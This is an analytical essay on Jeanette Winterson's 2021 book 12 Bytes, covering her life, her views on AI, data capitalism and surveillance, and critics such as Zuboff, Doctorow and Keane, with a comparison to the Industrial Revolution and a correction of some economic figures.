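# Jeanette Winterson on Big Tech, data and surveillance in 12 Bytes

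## How Winterson came to write 12 Bytes, 2000 to 2021

*12 Bytes* (2021) is a book of essays about artificial intelligence (AI) by the British novelist Jeanette Winterson. She likes the technology, but fears its owners and users more than the machines. Her plainest statement of this became the headline of an Irish Times interview, *I am not afraid of technology, I am afraid of humans* (2023). In it, she said she was troubled that a "small, secretive group of people" controls AI and releases only the information it wants to.

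The owners she has in mind are mostly Big Tech, the few very large technology companies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Microsoft. Much of their business is data capitalism, which earns money by collecting and using records of what people do. Winterson complains about this business throughout the essays, alongside writing about vampires, Buddhism, sex robots and the hope of living without a body. She is quite serious about that hope, and told Cripps (2022), in *The biggest threat to us all isn’t Brexit or Covid*, that she would love to have her brain uploaded to a computer if someone offered tomorrow.

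### Lancashire, the church and the novels

Winterson grew up in a small terraced house in Accrington, a Lancashire cotton town. John and Connie Winterson, a working-class Pentecostal couple, adopted her as a baby and intended her to become a missionary. She left home at 16, when she came out as a lesbian. She worked in a mental hospital and an ice-cream parlour before reading English at Oxford, according to Devers (2019) in *Weird science*. She told Ash, in *Jeanette Winterson wants more life*, how hard it was to be a working-class woman among so much privilege there. Her first novel, *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), turned her childhood into fiction.

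Lancashire and the church both influenced *12 Bytes*. Lancashire had the first vast cotton factories, and Winterson compares the arrival of AI with the Industrial Revolution that began in them. The church taught her to recognise preaching. In *Freewheeling Futures*, Allington quotes her line that people from religious homes are "fascinated and horrified in equal measure" by how much AI enthusiasts resemble old-time believers. Some of these enthusiasts expect the end of the world, while others expect rescue from work, misery and death.

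In a review titled *12 Bytes* for a journal of science and Christian faith, Koning (2022) found Winterson far more critical of the "Church of Big Tech" than of any traditional religion. In *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, Thomas-Corr (2021) thought Winterson had adopted the faith herself, and that her essays turn into a sermon on surrendering to a higher power whenever her scepticism fades. The book partly supports this reading, since Winterson describes AI as a new creed with its own priests and heretics, then openly hopes that its god will help to end suffering.

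By 2021 Winterson had been writing fiction about computers for two decades. *The PowerBook* (2000) is a novel about the internet and email. In *The Stone Gods* (2007) the narrator falls in love with a robot. *Frankissstein* (2019) retells Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in Brexit-era Britain, with a transgender doctor, a scientist who wants to upload the human brain and amoral salesmen of sex robots. When Devers interviewed her about that novel and mentioned a headline about Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, eavesdropping on its users, Winterson answered that "it's really upon us, and people don't get it". So she was already worried about public inattention before she wrote the essays. The *Frankenstein* story also suits her thesis, because its moral, according to the Irish Times, is that the problem was always society's response to the monster rather than the monster itself.

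Air Mail's *12 Bytes* (2021) explains that the essays grew out of the research for *Frankissstein*. Thomas-Corr had enjoyed the novel but felt at times that Winterson was trying to cram three years of articles from the *Atlantic*, *New Scientist* and *Wired* into it. All three magazines were in fact on Winterson's reading list.

### Kurzweil, and what the news left out

Winterson's reading began in 2009 with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. The "singularity" is the time, he predicts about 2045, when machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence by so much that life changes beyond recognition. He expects people to merge with the machines and escape their biological limits. In the introduction to Penguin's *12 Bytes* (2023), Winterson calls this an optimistic view of the future and says she had to read the book twice, the second time for the detail.

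*The Stone Gods* was already two years old, so Kurzweil did not give Winterson the subject, but he seems to have given her a sense that AI was really coming. Stubbings, in *The internet of things*, writes that Kurzweil persuaded her that the road to a full merger of people and AI is now irreversible. This matters for her politics because someone who thinks AI will arrive anyway is left arguing about who runs it and for whom, rather than whether to refuse it. Allington similarly takes her good cheer to be partly a choice, since AI is not going away and she sees no other way forward.

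After reading Kurzweil, she followed the news for years out of her own interest. She read about technology in *New Scientist*, *Wired*, the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*, and about money in the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*. Fewer novelists follow the companies' finances than read about robots, and her habit of doing both probably explains why *12 Bytes* contains so much about profit as well as the soul.

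Despite this reading, she felt she "wasn't seeing the bigger picture" of how people had got here and where they might go next. She wanted to know what the first machine age had done to those who lived through it, why so few women seemed interested in computing science, and whether that had always been so. She also wanted to consider AI alongside religion, philosophy, myth and literature, where people had been imagining other kinds of mind for thousands of years.

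Winterson draws partly on the literary critic Harold Bloom, who translated God's promised blessing in the Hebrew Bible as "More Life into a Time Without Boundaries". Bloom observed that most people chase space without boundaries instead. Winterson's examples are land-grabs, colonies and the space ventures of Richard Branson, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. She thinks computing could offer what the blessing promises, which is more time.

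### The book and its editions

12 Bytes is a collection of twelve essays of around 5,000 words each. A byte is a group of eight binary digits, the ones and zeros in which computers store data. Winterson divides the essays into four "zones". "The Past" covers Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage on his plans for a computer, and the punch-card looms that gave Babbage the idea. "What's Your Superpower" is the philosophical part and discusses the Gnostics, the Buddha and the search for immortality. "Sex and Other Stories" is about sex robots and gender. The last zone, "The Future", contains three essays.

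Fantasy Literature's reviewer liked *12 Bytes* and admired its essay on vampires and living forever, but thought "Loom with a View", which starts from the punch-card looms, was one of the weaker pieces because it covers large ideas too quickly. That is a problem for the book's critique of Big Tech, which relies on the history of the mills.

Winterson describes her aim as modest. She wants to reach readers who imagine that AI, biotech and Big Tech do not much interest them, and to show them that the stories are engaging, sometimes frightening and always connected. This aim follows from her thesis, because if a small group controls the technology while everyone else looks away, getting everyone else to look is a first step towards changing that. Cripps describes the book as opening up a conversation that Winterson thinks belongs too much to "geeky men". Publishers Weekly's *12 Bytes* (2021)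 highlights her demand for more women, people of colour and people with a humanities background to be involved, so that AI benefits "the many and not the few".

Winterson also warns readers that the book is not a history of AI or an account of Big Tech and its data, although she grants that the essays often stray into these subjects. She admits to some repetition, because the essays fit together like pieces of a jigsaw but must also stand alone. Her case against the companies is therefore spread across the book.

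Jonathan Cape published the British hardback of Winterson's *12 Bytes* (2021), but sources differ on the British publication day. Penguin's ebook listing gives 22 July 2021. Cripps gives 29 July in an interview from that month, which the *Independent*'s website now dates to February 2022. Grove Press published the book in the United States on 12 October 2021. Vintage published the British paperback on 13 October 2022, and the American paperback followed on 21 February 2023. Some editions are subtitled "How We Got Here, Where We Might Go Next" and others "How Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Way We Live and Love".

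Penguin advertises a new chapter in the paperback of Winterson's *12 Bytes* without naming its subject. The best guess is the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook made its goal when it renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture on the book, Keane (2025) quotes Winterson calling the metaverse "the next step on our evolutionary journey". The line seems to have been written after the name change, but Keane does not say which chapter it comes from. The account of how the book began is certainly older, because Literary Hub published most of the introduction as Winterson's *More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries*, an extract from the 2021 American edition.

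### What "AI" means in 2021

When Winterson writes about the AI of her day, she mostly means the software behind search engines, social media feeds and targeted advertising, along with face recognition, simple chatbots and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. She seldom means a system that can write an essay or a computer program on request, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, some weeks after the British paperback came out.

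She also means the internet of things, everyday objects such as fridges and thermostats that connect to the internet and report data. In a passage that Air Mail quotes, Winterson predicts that within 25 years smart homes, smart fabrics, implants, driverless cars and voice assistants will work together as one system around people and inside them. She told Cripps that brain implants now in trials might let people operate the internet of things by thought within a decade: "We won't need a device; we will be the device." Such a system would record almost all of a person's life, which is why she worries about surveillance.

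Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Winterson's AGI must also set its own goals and make its own decisions, and in Stubbings' account it programs and copies itself too. In the introduction she treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, though most people use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human.

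Thomas-Corr objects that Winterson blurs existing AI with AGI. To Thomas-Corr, existing AI was a fairly mundane mix of machine learning and large data sets, and AGI might never arrive. She relied on comparing the brainpower of current AI to an earthworm's, which was arguable in 2021 and is no use now. Her objection about blurring is stronger, but it weakens Winterson's hopes more than her critique, because a company doesn't need AGI to make money from the data a fridge or phone sends about its owner.

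Keane draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same book. He argues that "AI" covers too many different things to be a useful word, since a thermostat has little in common with a war game or a virtual pop star. He adds that the biggest technology companies profit from the catch-all label and that the public should reject it.

### Alternative intelligence

At the end of the introduction, Winterson proposes that AI should stand for "alternative intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". She writes that humans love separations and rank themselves above one another and above the rest of nature, which has left the planet in peril and people fighting for every last resource. She thinks the connection that computing offers could end this way of thinking "if we could get it right". In her view, people need all the intelligence they can get, human or machine, to avoid war and climate breakdown.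 The word "alternative" refers to the purpose of this intelligence, which she hopes will lead to a different way of running things from the one humans have managed so far.

Keane finds this unconvincing. He argues that Winterson never defines intelligence and overlooks decades of work by psychologists such as Howard Gardner, who hold that people have several intelligences, including gifts for language, music and movement. If human intelligence already comes in many forms, it is hard to say what machine intelligence is an alternative to. The phrase does fail as a definition, but it works better as a test of purpose, which Winterson applies to the industry as well as to the machines.

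Winterson is an enthusiast for AI and also one of the industry's critics. She hopes advanced AI will be free of human vices, since a machine need not care about owning things, but she fears that people will build those vices in. In a passage that Koning quotes, she writes, "We could create a god (AI) in our own image", and describes that god as warlike, needy and controlling. In her view, better bodies and cleverer tools will not by themselves make anyone kinder. Allington, who calls her guardedly optimistic and no cheerleader for Big Tech, quotes her asking what the point is of opening a garage with a finger if people remain violent, greedy and racist.

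Winterson's argument is weakest when she calls the technology neutral, as she often does. She writes that we need not fear it because "it's how we use it that matters". Keane responds by citing Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who taught that print, radio and television shaped the people who used them, whatever the content. Keane gives the example of mobile phones. People stopped memorising numbers and getting lost in cities, and the technology's owners didn't have to intend either change. If McLuhan was right, replacing bad owners with good ones would solve only part of the problem.

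Winterson partly concedes this in 12 Bytes, writing that "AI will not be a tool for long" because she expects it to become a form of life that outsmarts people. Blaming humans makes most sense while they are in charge, and she does not count on that lasting. She told The Irish Times that people should use AI while they control it, "because we don't know how long it will be".

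## Data collection and surveillance in the 2021 essays

Winterson expects people to lose control of AI one day, but she thinks they have already given up control of their data. In a passage that Stubbings quotes, Winterson writes that people have "signed up to levels of surveillance dictators could only dream about". They did so voluntarily, because companies offered free or cheap ways to keep up with friends or find their way across a city.

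Winterson argues that companies offer convenient services, record what each person does with them, and use the records to predict what that person will do next. Software makes the prediction by comparing the person's record with millions of others. The company then sells the prediction, usually to an advertiser, or uses it to change what the person sees. For example, someone who looks up running shoes and knee pain on the same evening may see an advertisement for cushioned trainers by morning.

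Data extraction means taking users' records. Winterson calls the steering of users "behavioural nudging", and Keane lists what she thinks it is for: to keep users on the platform for longer, get them to part with more personal data and sell them things. She calls the result "digital drug addicts". Nudging therefore feeds data extraction, since a person who stays longer leaves a longer record, which improves the next prediction.

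Winterson also thinks the industry describes this trade dishonestly. "We share," she writes. "Big Tech collects." Koning quotes her asking, "Did you imagine you owned your face?", a joke aimed at the phrase "sharing economy", because sharing is not normally a financial transaction.

### Zuboff's account of the business

The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff gives the fullest account of the mechanism in the book chapter *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"). She calls the business surveillance capitalism, an economy in which companies turn records of behaviour into predictions and sell them.

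Zuboff traces surveillance capitalism to Google after the dot-com crash of 2000. Google already logged people's searches. When investors began to lose confidence, its leaders used the logs to predict which advertisements each user would click on. The logs held more information than Google needed to improve its search engine, and Zuboff calls this excess "behavioural surplus". It includes details that few people would think of as information, such as whether someone uses exclamation marks or how strong the colours in their photos are. Google's revenue rose by 3,590 per cent between 2000 and 2004. Zuboff attributes this growth to the surplus, though a good search engine and a fast-growing internet must have helped.

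The buyers in this market are other businesses, and they no longer come only from advertising. Zuboff's best example is Ford, whose chief executive, Jim Hackett, talked in 2018 about collecting data from the 100 million people who travel in Ford vehicles. He pointed out that Ford's lending business already had data on what its customers earned, where they worked and whether they were married.

Zuboff argues that competition makes data collection worse. Companies first want more data, then more kinds of data, which is why they moved from the desktop computer to the phone, the car and the home. Eventually, she argues, they find that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. She quotes a data scientist who compared this to writing music: "we let the music make them dance".

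Shoshana Zuboff insists that digital technology could exist without surveillance capitalism. This is a more careful version of Winterson's claim that she fears humans and not machines, because it blames a particular way of making money. Winterson sometimes blames human nature instead. Keane complains that after describing how people are nudged, she concludes that "the evil is in our hearts", when citizens should fear the companies that harvest data and the states that back them. He is right that her conclusion weakens her case, because governments can do little about human nature but can regulate a business model.

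There is no good evidence that Winterson took the argument from Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Winterson names Kurzweil, Bloom and half a dozen newspapers and magazines in her introduction, but not Zuboff. Both women describe FBLearner Flow, Facebook's in-house machine-learning system, in terms of a "prediction engine", but Zuboff cites a 2018 news report about a leaked Facebook document, which Winterson could have read herself.

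One Goodreads reviewer objects that FBLearner Flow is not the engine Winterson describes, only a platform where engineers train and run models. The reviewer has a point about the software, but Winterson was right about its purpose. In a company post that Zuboff quotes, Facebook boasted that its prediction service made more than 6 million predictions per second.

### The fridge that locks itself

Winterson's main example of where this leads is the smart home. In Cripps' summary, its fridge locks itself when the owner eats too much, while other devices track the owner's health and anticipate every need. Another Goodreads reviewer mentions a device that books a therapy appointment when it detects someone is doing badly. The reviewer was annoyed that Winterson gives no source for these plans and simply assures readers, "I'm not making any of this up." The complaint is fair, since a reader can't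 tell whether the fridge is a product, a patent or a sales pitch. Thomas-Corr lists "empathetic fridges" among the things Winterson treats as already here.

The example is still useful because it needs only ordinary technology. To lock at the right moment, the fridge has to record when the door opens, what leaves the shelves and preferably who took it. If the fridge sends that record to the manufacturer's servers instead of keeping it in the fridge, the manufacturer can see what the household eats. It could use the record to reorder milk. Unless the law or the contract forbids it, it could also tell a supermarket when the household is about to run out of something, or tell an insurer what the household eats late at night.

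The lock raises the separate question of who decides how much food is too much. The owner might set the limit, but an insurer might also offer a discount to customers who let it do so. The insurer would then no longer have to persuade those customers to eat less.

A health tracker records data such as pulse, sleep and weight, which the company behind the device or its app usually holds. A doctor could use this data to catch an illness early, and an advertiser could use it to sell pills to people who sleep badly. The therapy appointment requires a further step, because the system has to infer from other records that someone is unhappy. The most sensitive record in a smart home may therefore be an inference rather than something a resident entered. Zuboff describes companies similarly inferring facts that users did not or would not provide.

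Keane takes such worries less seriously, and includes fear of eavesdropping toys and hacked fridges among examples of people projecting their anxieties onto objects. But the fear of eavesdropping had some basis. Zuboff cites reports that Germany banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla as an "espionage device" in 2017, and that Google's Nest home-security system contained an undisclosed microphone.

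### From the phone to the implant, and Pegasus

People can still get away from their devices by leaving the house or leaving their phone at home. The brain implants that Winterson predicts would take away that choice, which is the darker meaning of her remark that "we will be the device". An implant that switches on the lights when its owner thinks of doing so must record at least some brain activity. The maker would probably hold that record, and might learn about the owner's attention, mood or health from the same signals. This is speculation, as was Winterson's ten-year timetable, but the implants she describes would raise the same data problem as the fridge, and their owners could not unplug them.

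Winterson told Cripps that the change would feel like magic and that people would accept it gradually, because "each step is incremental". They might then discover it was too late and they were "in a Big Brother situation". In a fully smart house, she said, "Everything that you do will actually be known", which changes what it means to have a private self.

This surveillance is avoidable, even with the implant. In *What If People Were Sensors, Not Things to be Sensed?*, the Canadian-British writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2015) asked why an implant's maker should hold its data at all. He suggested keeping the data in the implant or on the owner's own network, with the company's servers storing only encrypted backups that only the owner could read. His reason was partly practical, since large collections of private data attract thieves and "they all leak eventually". Winterson's smart home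 would be much less alarming if it worked like this. A fridge can count yoghurts without sending the records to anyone, so the surveillance comes from a decision about where to send them.

Cripps spoke to Winterson in July 2021, just after the Pegasus scandal broke. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can turn a phone into a round-the-clock surveillance device, and its targets included journalists and politicians. Winterson said, "That's going to be the new normal", and that people were "already living in a high-surveillance state".

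Pegasus does not fit her argument about data capitalism very well. A government chose its victims and broke into their phones; they had not traded their privacy for a convenient service. Such break-ins are expensive and hardly practical for a whole population. Pegasus does show how much someone can learn from a phone once they get inside it, but a government does not always need to break in. In a summary of his later work on Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow recalls that China ordered Apple to remove apps that gave Chinese users some privacy from the state. The order worked because Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run.

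### "Freely, willingly, actually without noticing"

Winterson says people accepted all this "freely, willingly, actually without noticing". The phrase contradicts itself, since nobody can willingly accept something they haven't noticed, and the contradiction is probably deliberate. Such acceptance would not be valid consent under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

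"Without noticing" also understates the companies' responsibility. Zuboff argues that they work hard to keep users ignorant. By her account, Google's scientists described methods for finding data that people had chosen to keep private. If so, users fail to notice partly because the companies designed it that way, and Winterson blames users too much.

The word "freely" has a similar problem. Someone whose family, football team and school parents' group all use one app can't refuse its terms without losing touch with them. Doctorow calls this lock-in. He also rejects the popular saying that people who don't pay for a product are the product, because a monopoly can treat its paying customers the same way. Some people, such as children and guests whose voices reach the smart speaker, never get to agree or refuse.

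Winterson is partly right, though. By 2021 most users knew roughly that free services made money from their data, and they kept using them, often because the services were very good. It seems fairest to say that people agreed to the service and put up with the collection, with no real way of knowing how extensive it was.

Better consent forms have done little to change this. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, writes that after the GDPR and a similar Californian law, organisations everywhere adjusted their newsletter sign-ups while "the data overlords marched on". Zuboff instead asks who has the right to know something, and who decides. Her example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. Years after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still led to the foreclosure notice. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people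 could ask for the removal of such links, a right that did not depend on any consent form.

Her approach also suits one of Winterson's better observations, quoted by Allington, that "fewer and fewer people will know how the systems that control us actually ...". Allington wonders whether people ever did know. But even if villagers did not understand the telephone exchange, it did not collect daily data on what was in their fridges.

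### Doctorow's objection to mind control

In August 2020 Doctorow wrote a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, in reply to Zuboff. He shares her alarm about Big Tech's influence but thinks she has mistaken its source. In the Boing Boing summary he says she gives the companies "far too much credit". He does not believe that they used data to build a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners, or that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then hijacked it to make everyone racist.

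Doctorow blames monopoly instead. If the only search engine most people use gives a wrong answer, people will believe it without any psychological trick. When four or five companies dominate an industry, they can easily agree on the laws they want and have plenty of money to get them. The people qualified to regulate them have often worked for them. He still considers surveillance an urgent problem, because companies and governments can use the files it produces to silence opponents.

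The disagreement leads to different remedies. As Doctorow reads her, Zuboff thinks data gives the companies an advantage that breaking them up would not remove. He thinks the right first step is to enforce antitrust laws. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) thought both were right.

Winterson's argument is less vulnerable to Doctorow's objection than Zuboff's is, because much of it is about data collection. Her example of a self-locking fridge fits Doctorow's theory better than Zuboff's. The fridge controls its owner without changing anyone's mind, just as lock-in lets a manufacturer decide how people may use a device and who may repair it. Her claims about nudging are more vulnerable because they need evidence that the nudges work.

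Doctorow had not changed his mind by autumn 2026. *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports a talk at Harvard in which he described how platforms decay. They attract users with promises, such as respecting their privacy, then betray those users to business customers, and finally betray the business customers too. Users end up hating the service but struggle to leave.

### Social credit, Trump and Brexit

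According to Stubbings, *12 Bytes* relies on China's social credit scores, the 2016 American election and that year's Brexit referendum to show that controlling people through data has serious consequences. Winterson warns more generally that an ideal with an algorithm "easily becomes a tool for coercion and control", but none of the three cases supports this warning as well as she supposed.

Vincent Brussee, a researcher on China, argues in *Social Credit* (2023) that, contrary to popular belief, the Chinese state does not use mass surveillance and AI to calculate a single national score for every citizen. Social credit is a patchwork of company records, government blacklists and local trials, much of it fairly low-tech. It can still be coercive, since people who defy a court order to pay a debt may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. But a court blacklists them for something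 they have already failed to do, which has little to do with an algorithm predicting their behaviour. China has far more intrusive surveillance, including the face recognition that Keane mentions, and Winterson would have done better to rely on that.

Cambridge Analytica is the company usually cited as the link between data collection and the two votes of 2016, the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. It acquired information about tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that some of their friends had taken. Most of these users had never agreed to share their information. The company later worked for Donald Trump's campaign. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, investigated for three years and sent her final findings to Parliament in October 2020, nine months before *12 Bytes* came out. She found that the company had not been involved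 in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about data belonging to the UK Independence Party. It used mostly widely available techniques, and some of its own staff doubted that they worked. Its claim to hold 5,000 pieces of data on every American adult appeared to be exaggerated.

Campaigns did target voters, however. Lucas points out that Barack Obama's campaigns pioneered using detailed data to aim messages at small groups of voters. Data scientists, sometimes the same ones, later took these skills to Trump and to Vote Leave, the official Brexit campaign. The practice caused much more alarm once the other side was using it. Denham's findings leave little doubt that people's data was misused, but she did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. Winterson's examples therefore support her complaint about data extraction much more strongly than her claim that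 it decided elections.

### When the chatbot keeps the record

Since Winterson wrote the essays, chatbots have given companies a new source of data. Someone asking a chatbot about knee pain may explain how it started and mention other personal details, which a search engine would have to infer from the query. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The change took effect that December, though not in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements.

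OpenAI followed in January 2026 with plans to test advertisements matched to the subject of the conversation on some American users of ChatGPT. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not sell them users' data. Those promises rule out some of the worst possibilities, but they are compatible with the business Winterson describes, because an advertiser can pay to reach people who are worried about their knees without seeing what they typed.

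## Ownership, wealth and remedies in the 2021 essays

Part of Winterson's complaint about data is that companies earn billions from records of what people do and return very little of that money to them. Keane notes that she says she "admires" capitalism, but she objects to how few people own the new machines and how lightly the law regulates those owners. Her main evidence is what happened in Lancashire during the Industrial Revolution.

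### The lesson of the cotton mills

In her introduction, Winterson writes that the first cotton factories "changed life on earth for everyone". She argues, roughly, that machines let each worker make far more cloth, but the mill owners kept most of the gains while the workers put up with low pay and long hours. Protection came decades later, after workers had fought for it and Parliament had passed laws. AI also raises output, and again a few people own it, so Winterson expects the owners to keep the gains unless governments step in early. Stubbings finds this convincing, and agrees that without the political will to legislate, people are "doomed to repeat the mistakes of the past".

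The early history fits her account well. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* reports that the new textile machines did not need skilled workers, so factories often cut costs by hiring children instead of adults. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed the machines in response. CPA Canada's *Rage against the machine* recounts that wages in the wool trade fell by almost half in the first two decades of the nineteenth century. The Luddites assassinated one factory owner, and the state put down the movement with executions and armed force.

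Wages across the country did little better. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. The law was also slow to protect workers. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. Parliament passed acts to protect mill children in 1802 and 1819, but mill owners largely ignored them because almost nobody checked. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills. It differed from the earlier acts because it created inspectors to enforce the ban, though only four for the whole country.

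It is less clear that struggle and law raised wages. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl use Allen's research to argue that wages rose quickly once unions could stand up to employers, though they admit that much else was changing at the same time. Allen himself put more weight on investment, and wages began to catch up around the middle of the century, when most workers still had no union. Winterson's history therefore explains shorter hours and the end of child labour better than it explains higher pay.

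### Where the comparison is weak

A mill hand sold twelve hours of the day and went hungry without the wages, whereas most Facebook users give up data while doing something like looking at a cousin's wedding photos, and still have the photos and the rest of the day. In *Is Data Labor?* (2024), Jonker, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, says this is why the idea of users as workers sounds odd. People think of work as something that takes effort and matters to others, and scrolling seldom does either.

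Jonker still thinks the comparison is useful, because users and workers both have little bargaining power. A single weaver who walked out of a mill did not harm its owner, just as a single person who leaves Facebook does not harm the company. Both also lose a lot by leaving. Labour law exists partly to correct this imbalance, so Jonker argues that similar law could help users act together, for example through "data strikes".

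The mills were also easier to regulate. Parliament could send an inspector to a building in Lancashire, but a company in California can serve a user in Accrington from a computer in Ireland. No single parliament has the control over Google that Westminster had over the mills. Posner and Weyl go further and describe the market for data as almost completely unaffected by borders and government regulation, which was an exaggeration even in 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

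The most serious weakness of Winterson's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is that it is too hopeful. Mill owners needed workers, so a strike could hurt them, and competition for workers could eventually push up wages. If AI can do most of the work that people do, its owners will need workers far less. Workers would then lose the bargaining power that strikes depend on and would have to rely on their votes. The Industrial Revolution gives little guidance here, because its machines replaced particular skills and still left plenty of jobs.

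Recent figures show that owners have been gaining at workers' expense, though this began long before AI. Slashdot, summarising a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that American workers received 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Corporate profits rose from 7 to 11.7 per cent over the same period. Big Tech can explain only part of this. Quartz's *A new study of workers’ falling share of income pins blame* describes research by five economists who blamed "superstar" firms, which take most of a market and are so profitable that they pay out a smaller share of their sales in wages. Google and Facebook are obvious examples, but the economists also found markets becoming more concentrated in manufacturing, retail, finance and transport.

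### Wealth creation and wealth extraction

Winterson's harshest economic charge is against Amazon, Google and Facebook. Allington quotes her: "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." A company creates wealth when it makes something worth more to people than it cost to produce, and extracts wealth when it uses its position to take a larger share of what others have made.

Suppose a potter sells mugs for £20 each through an online marketplace that keeps £3 per mug. If the marketplace found the buyer and the potter could easily sell elsewhere, the £3 is a fair price for a useful service. Then nearly all buyers move to that marketplace, and it raises its fee to £7 without doing more for the potter. The extra £4 is extraction, and it leaves the potter with less to pay an assistant. *Work in digital capitalism* (2026) makes this point about such markets in general. The owner's cut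 comes out of the seller's income, so the seller cannot pay it out in wages.

Google and Facebook use data and posts from users as their raw material. Posner and Weyl treat these users as unpaid workers with very few possible employers. They say the companies can hold the wage at zero, or more exactly at the value of the free service. That service can be worth a lot. In *Should Social Media Companies Pay Us For Our Data?* (2018), Vanek Smith values one Saturday's free services, including a plumbing video, a map and a restaurant guide, at about $130. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Weyl, also want companies to pay for data, but they say the digital economy delivers a "massive surplus to users".

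Winterson is therefore wrong to say that these companies do not create wealth. They both create and extract it, and the balance has probably shifted over time. In a Columbia News interview, *Can Economic Growth and Egalitarianism Become Balanced?*, the American legal scholar Tim Wu describes this shift as a move from "enablement" to "extraction". He recalls that Amazon was once a good place for small sellers to make money, and that Google had almost no advertisements. In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), Wu uses the phrase "wealth extraction", as Winterson did in 2021, but he grants that the platforms provide great convenience.

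*We All Work for Facebook* (Gershon, 2019) reports an estimate by Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that many Americans would earn $500 to $1,000 a year if companies paid for their data. The upper figure looks too high for that time. Paying $1,000 to each of some 250 million American adults would have cost about $250 billion, and Google's parent company and Facebook together took in less than $200 billion worldwide in 2018. Even if those two had paid out all their revenue, other companies that use data would have had to contribute a great deal.

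### Amazon's $10,000 a second and Facebook's 1 per cent

In discussing Winterson's account of capitalism, Keane repeats the claims that Amazon "makes" $10,000 a second and that Facebook spends 1 per cent of its revenues on wages. He explicitly credits the Facebook figure to her. The Amazon figure is about right if "makes" means sales, but the Facebook figure is wrong.

At $10,000 a second, Amazon would make about $315 billion a year, which falls between its sales of $281 billion in 2019 and $386 billion in 2020. But most of that money went to suppliers, delivery drivers, warehouse staff and others. Amazon's profit in 2020 was $21 billion, or about $675 a second, so a reader who takes the $10,000 to be profit will overestimate it about fifteenfold.

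Facebook's sales in 2020 were about $86 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $860 million. Shared among the 58,600 people it employed at the end of the year, this would have been less than $15,000 each, but Facebook reported that its median employee earned about $263,000.

The mistake probably came from a calculation that used Facebook's stock-market value instead of its sales. People often cite *Radical Markets* as the source of a similar figure, that Facebook pays workers about 1 per cent of its "value" each year, which seems to mean stock-market value. Weyl's comparison of Facebook with Walmart, as Vanek Smith reports it, also uses stock-market value. Facebook's 2017 figures fit this explanation too. It had about 25,000 employees at the end of the year and median pay of about $240,000, which suggests a wage bill of around $6 billion. That was roughly 15 per cent of its sales for the year,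 but only a little over 1 per cent of its market value of about $500 billion.

These percentages mean very different things, because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while the wages are for a single year.

Winterson's figure is wrong, but the correct ones also show how few people share in Facebook's success. Gershon cites a New York Times analysis that found a profit of just under $635,000 for each Facebook employee, compared with $4,288 at Walmart. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues made what they call "primitive" estimates of the share of income that leading technology companies pay to workers, and found it was a small fraction of the usual 60 to 70 per cent. These findings show that Facebook's money reaches far fewer households than Walmart's, but neither proves extraction, because a small staff can serve a billion people with a program that costs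 little to copy.

Amazon employed about 1.3 million people at the end of 2020, many of them in warehouses, and its median pay was about $29,000. Its warehouses resemble the cotton mills much more closely than anything at Facebook does, and the old questions about pay, hours and safety apply there whether or not data counts as labour.

### Who builds the machines

Winterson also thinks that too narrow a group of people is designing the technology. Keane reports her figure that 80 per cent of AI engineers are men. She doesn't accept that women lack the talent or interest. "Men invented the geek-gene," she writes in a line that Stubbings quotes, "and then worshipped it as God-given." She points to women such as Ada Lovelace and the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson, whose work others overlooked or treated as exceptional.

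This affects the machines through both their data and their design. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples, so it also picks up any prejudice in them. Winterson describes data sets as stories, and in Stubbings' account she warns that stories mostly written by men and about men will produce AI that strengthens the same inequalities. Reuters reported in 2018, for example, that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs. Nobody had told the software to prefer men, but because most of the CVs came from men, it treated being male as a sign of a good applicant and learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

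Design depends on what people choose to build and for whom. Winterson's bluntest example is the sex robot. She says the industry aims 95 per cent of its products at men. Some dolls simulate resistance so that the owner can act out a rape. She makes the same point more lightly in a passage that Koning quotes, writing "That used to be called a wife" about digital assistants, which are clever, considerate, always available and mostly free.

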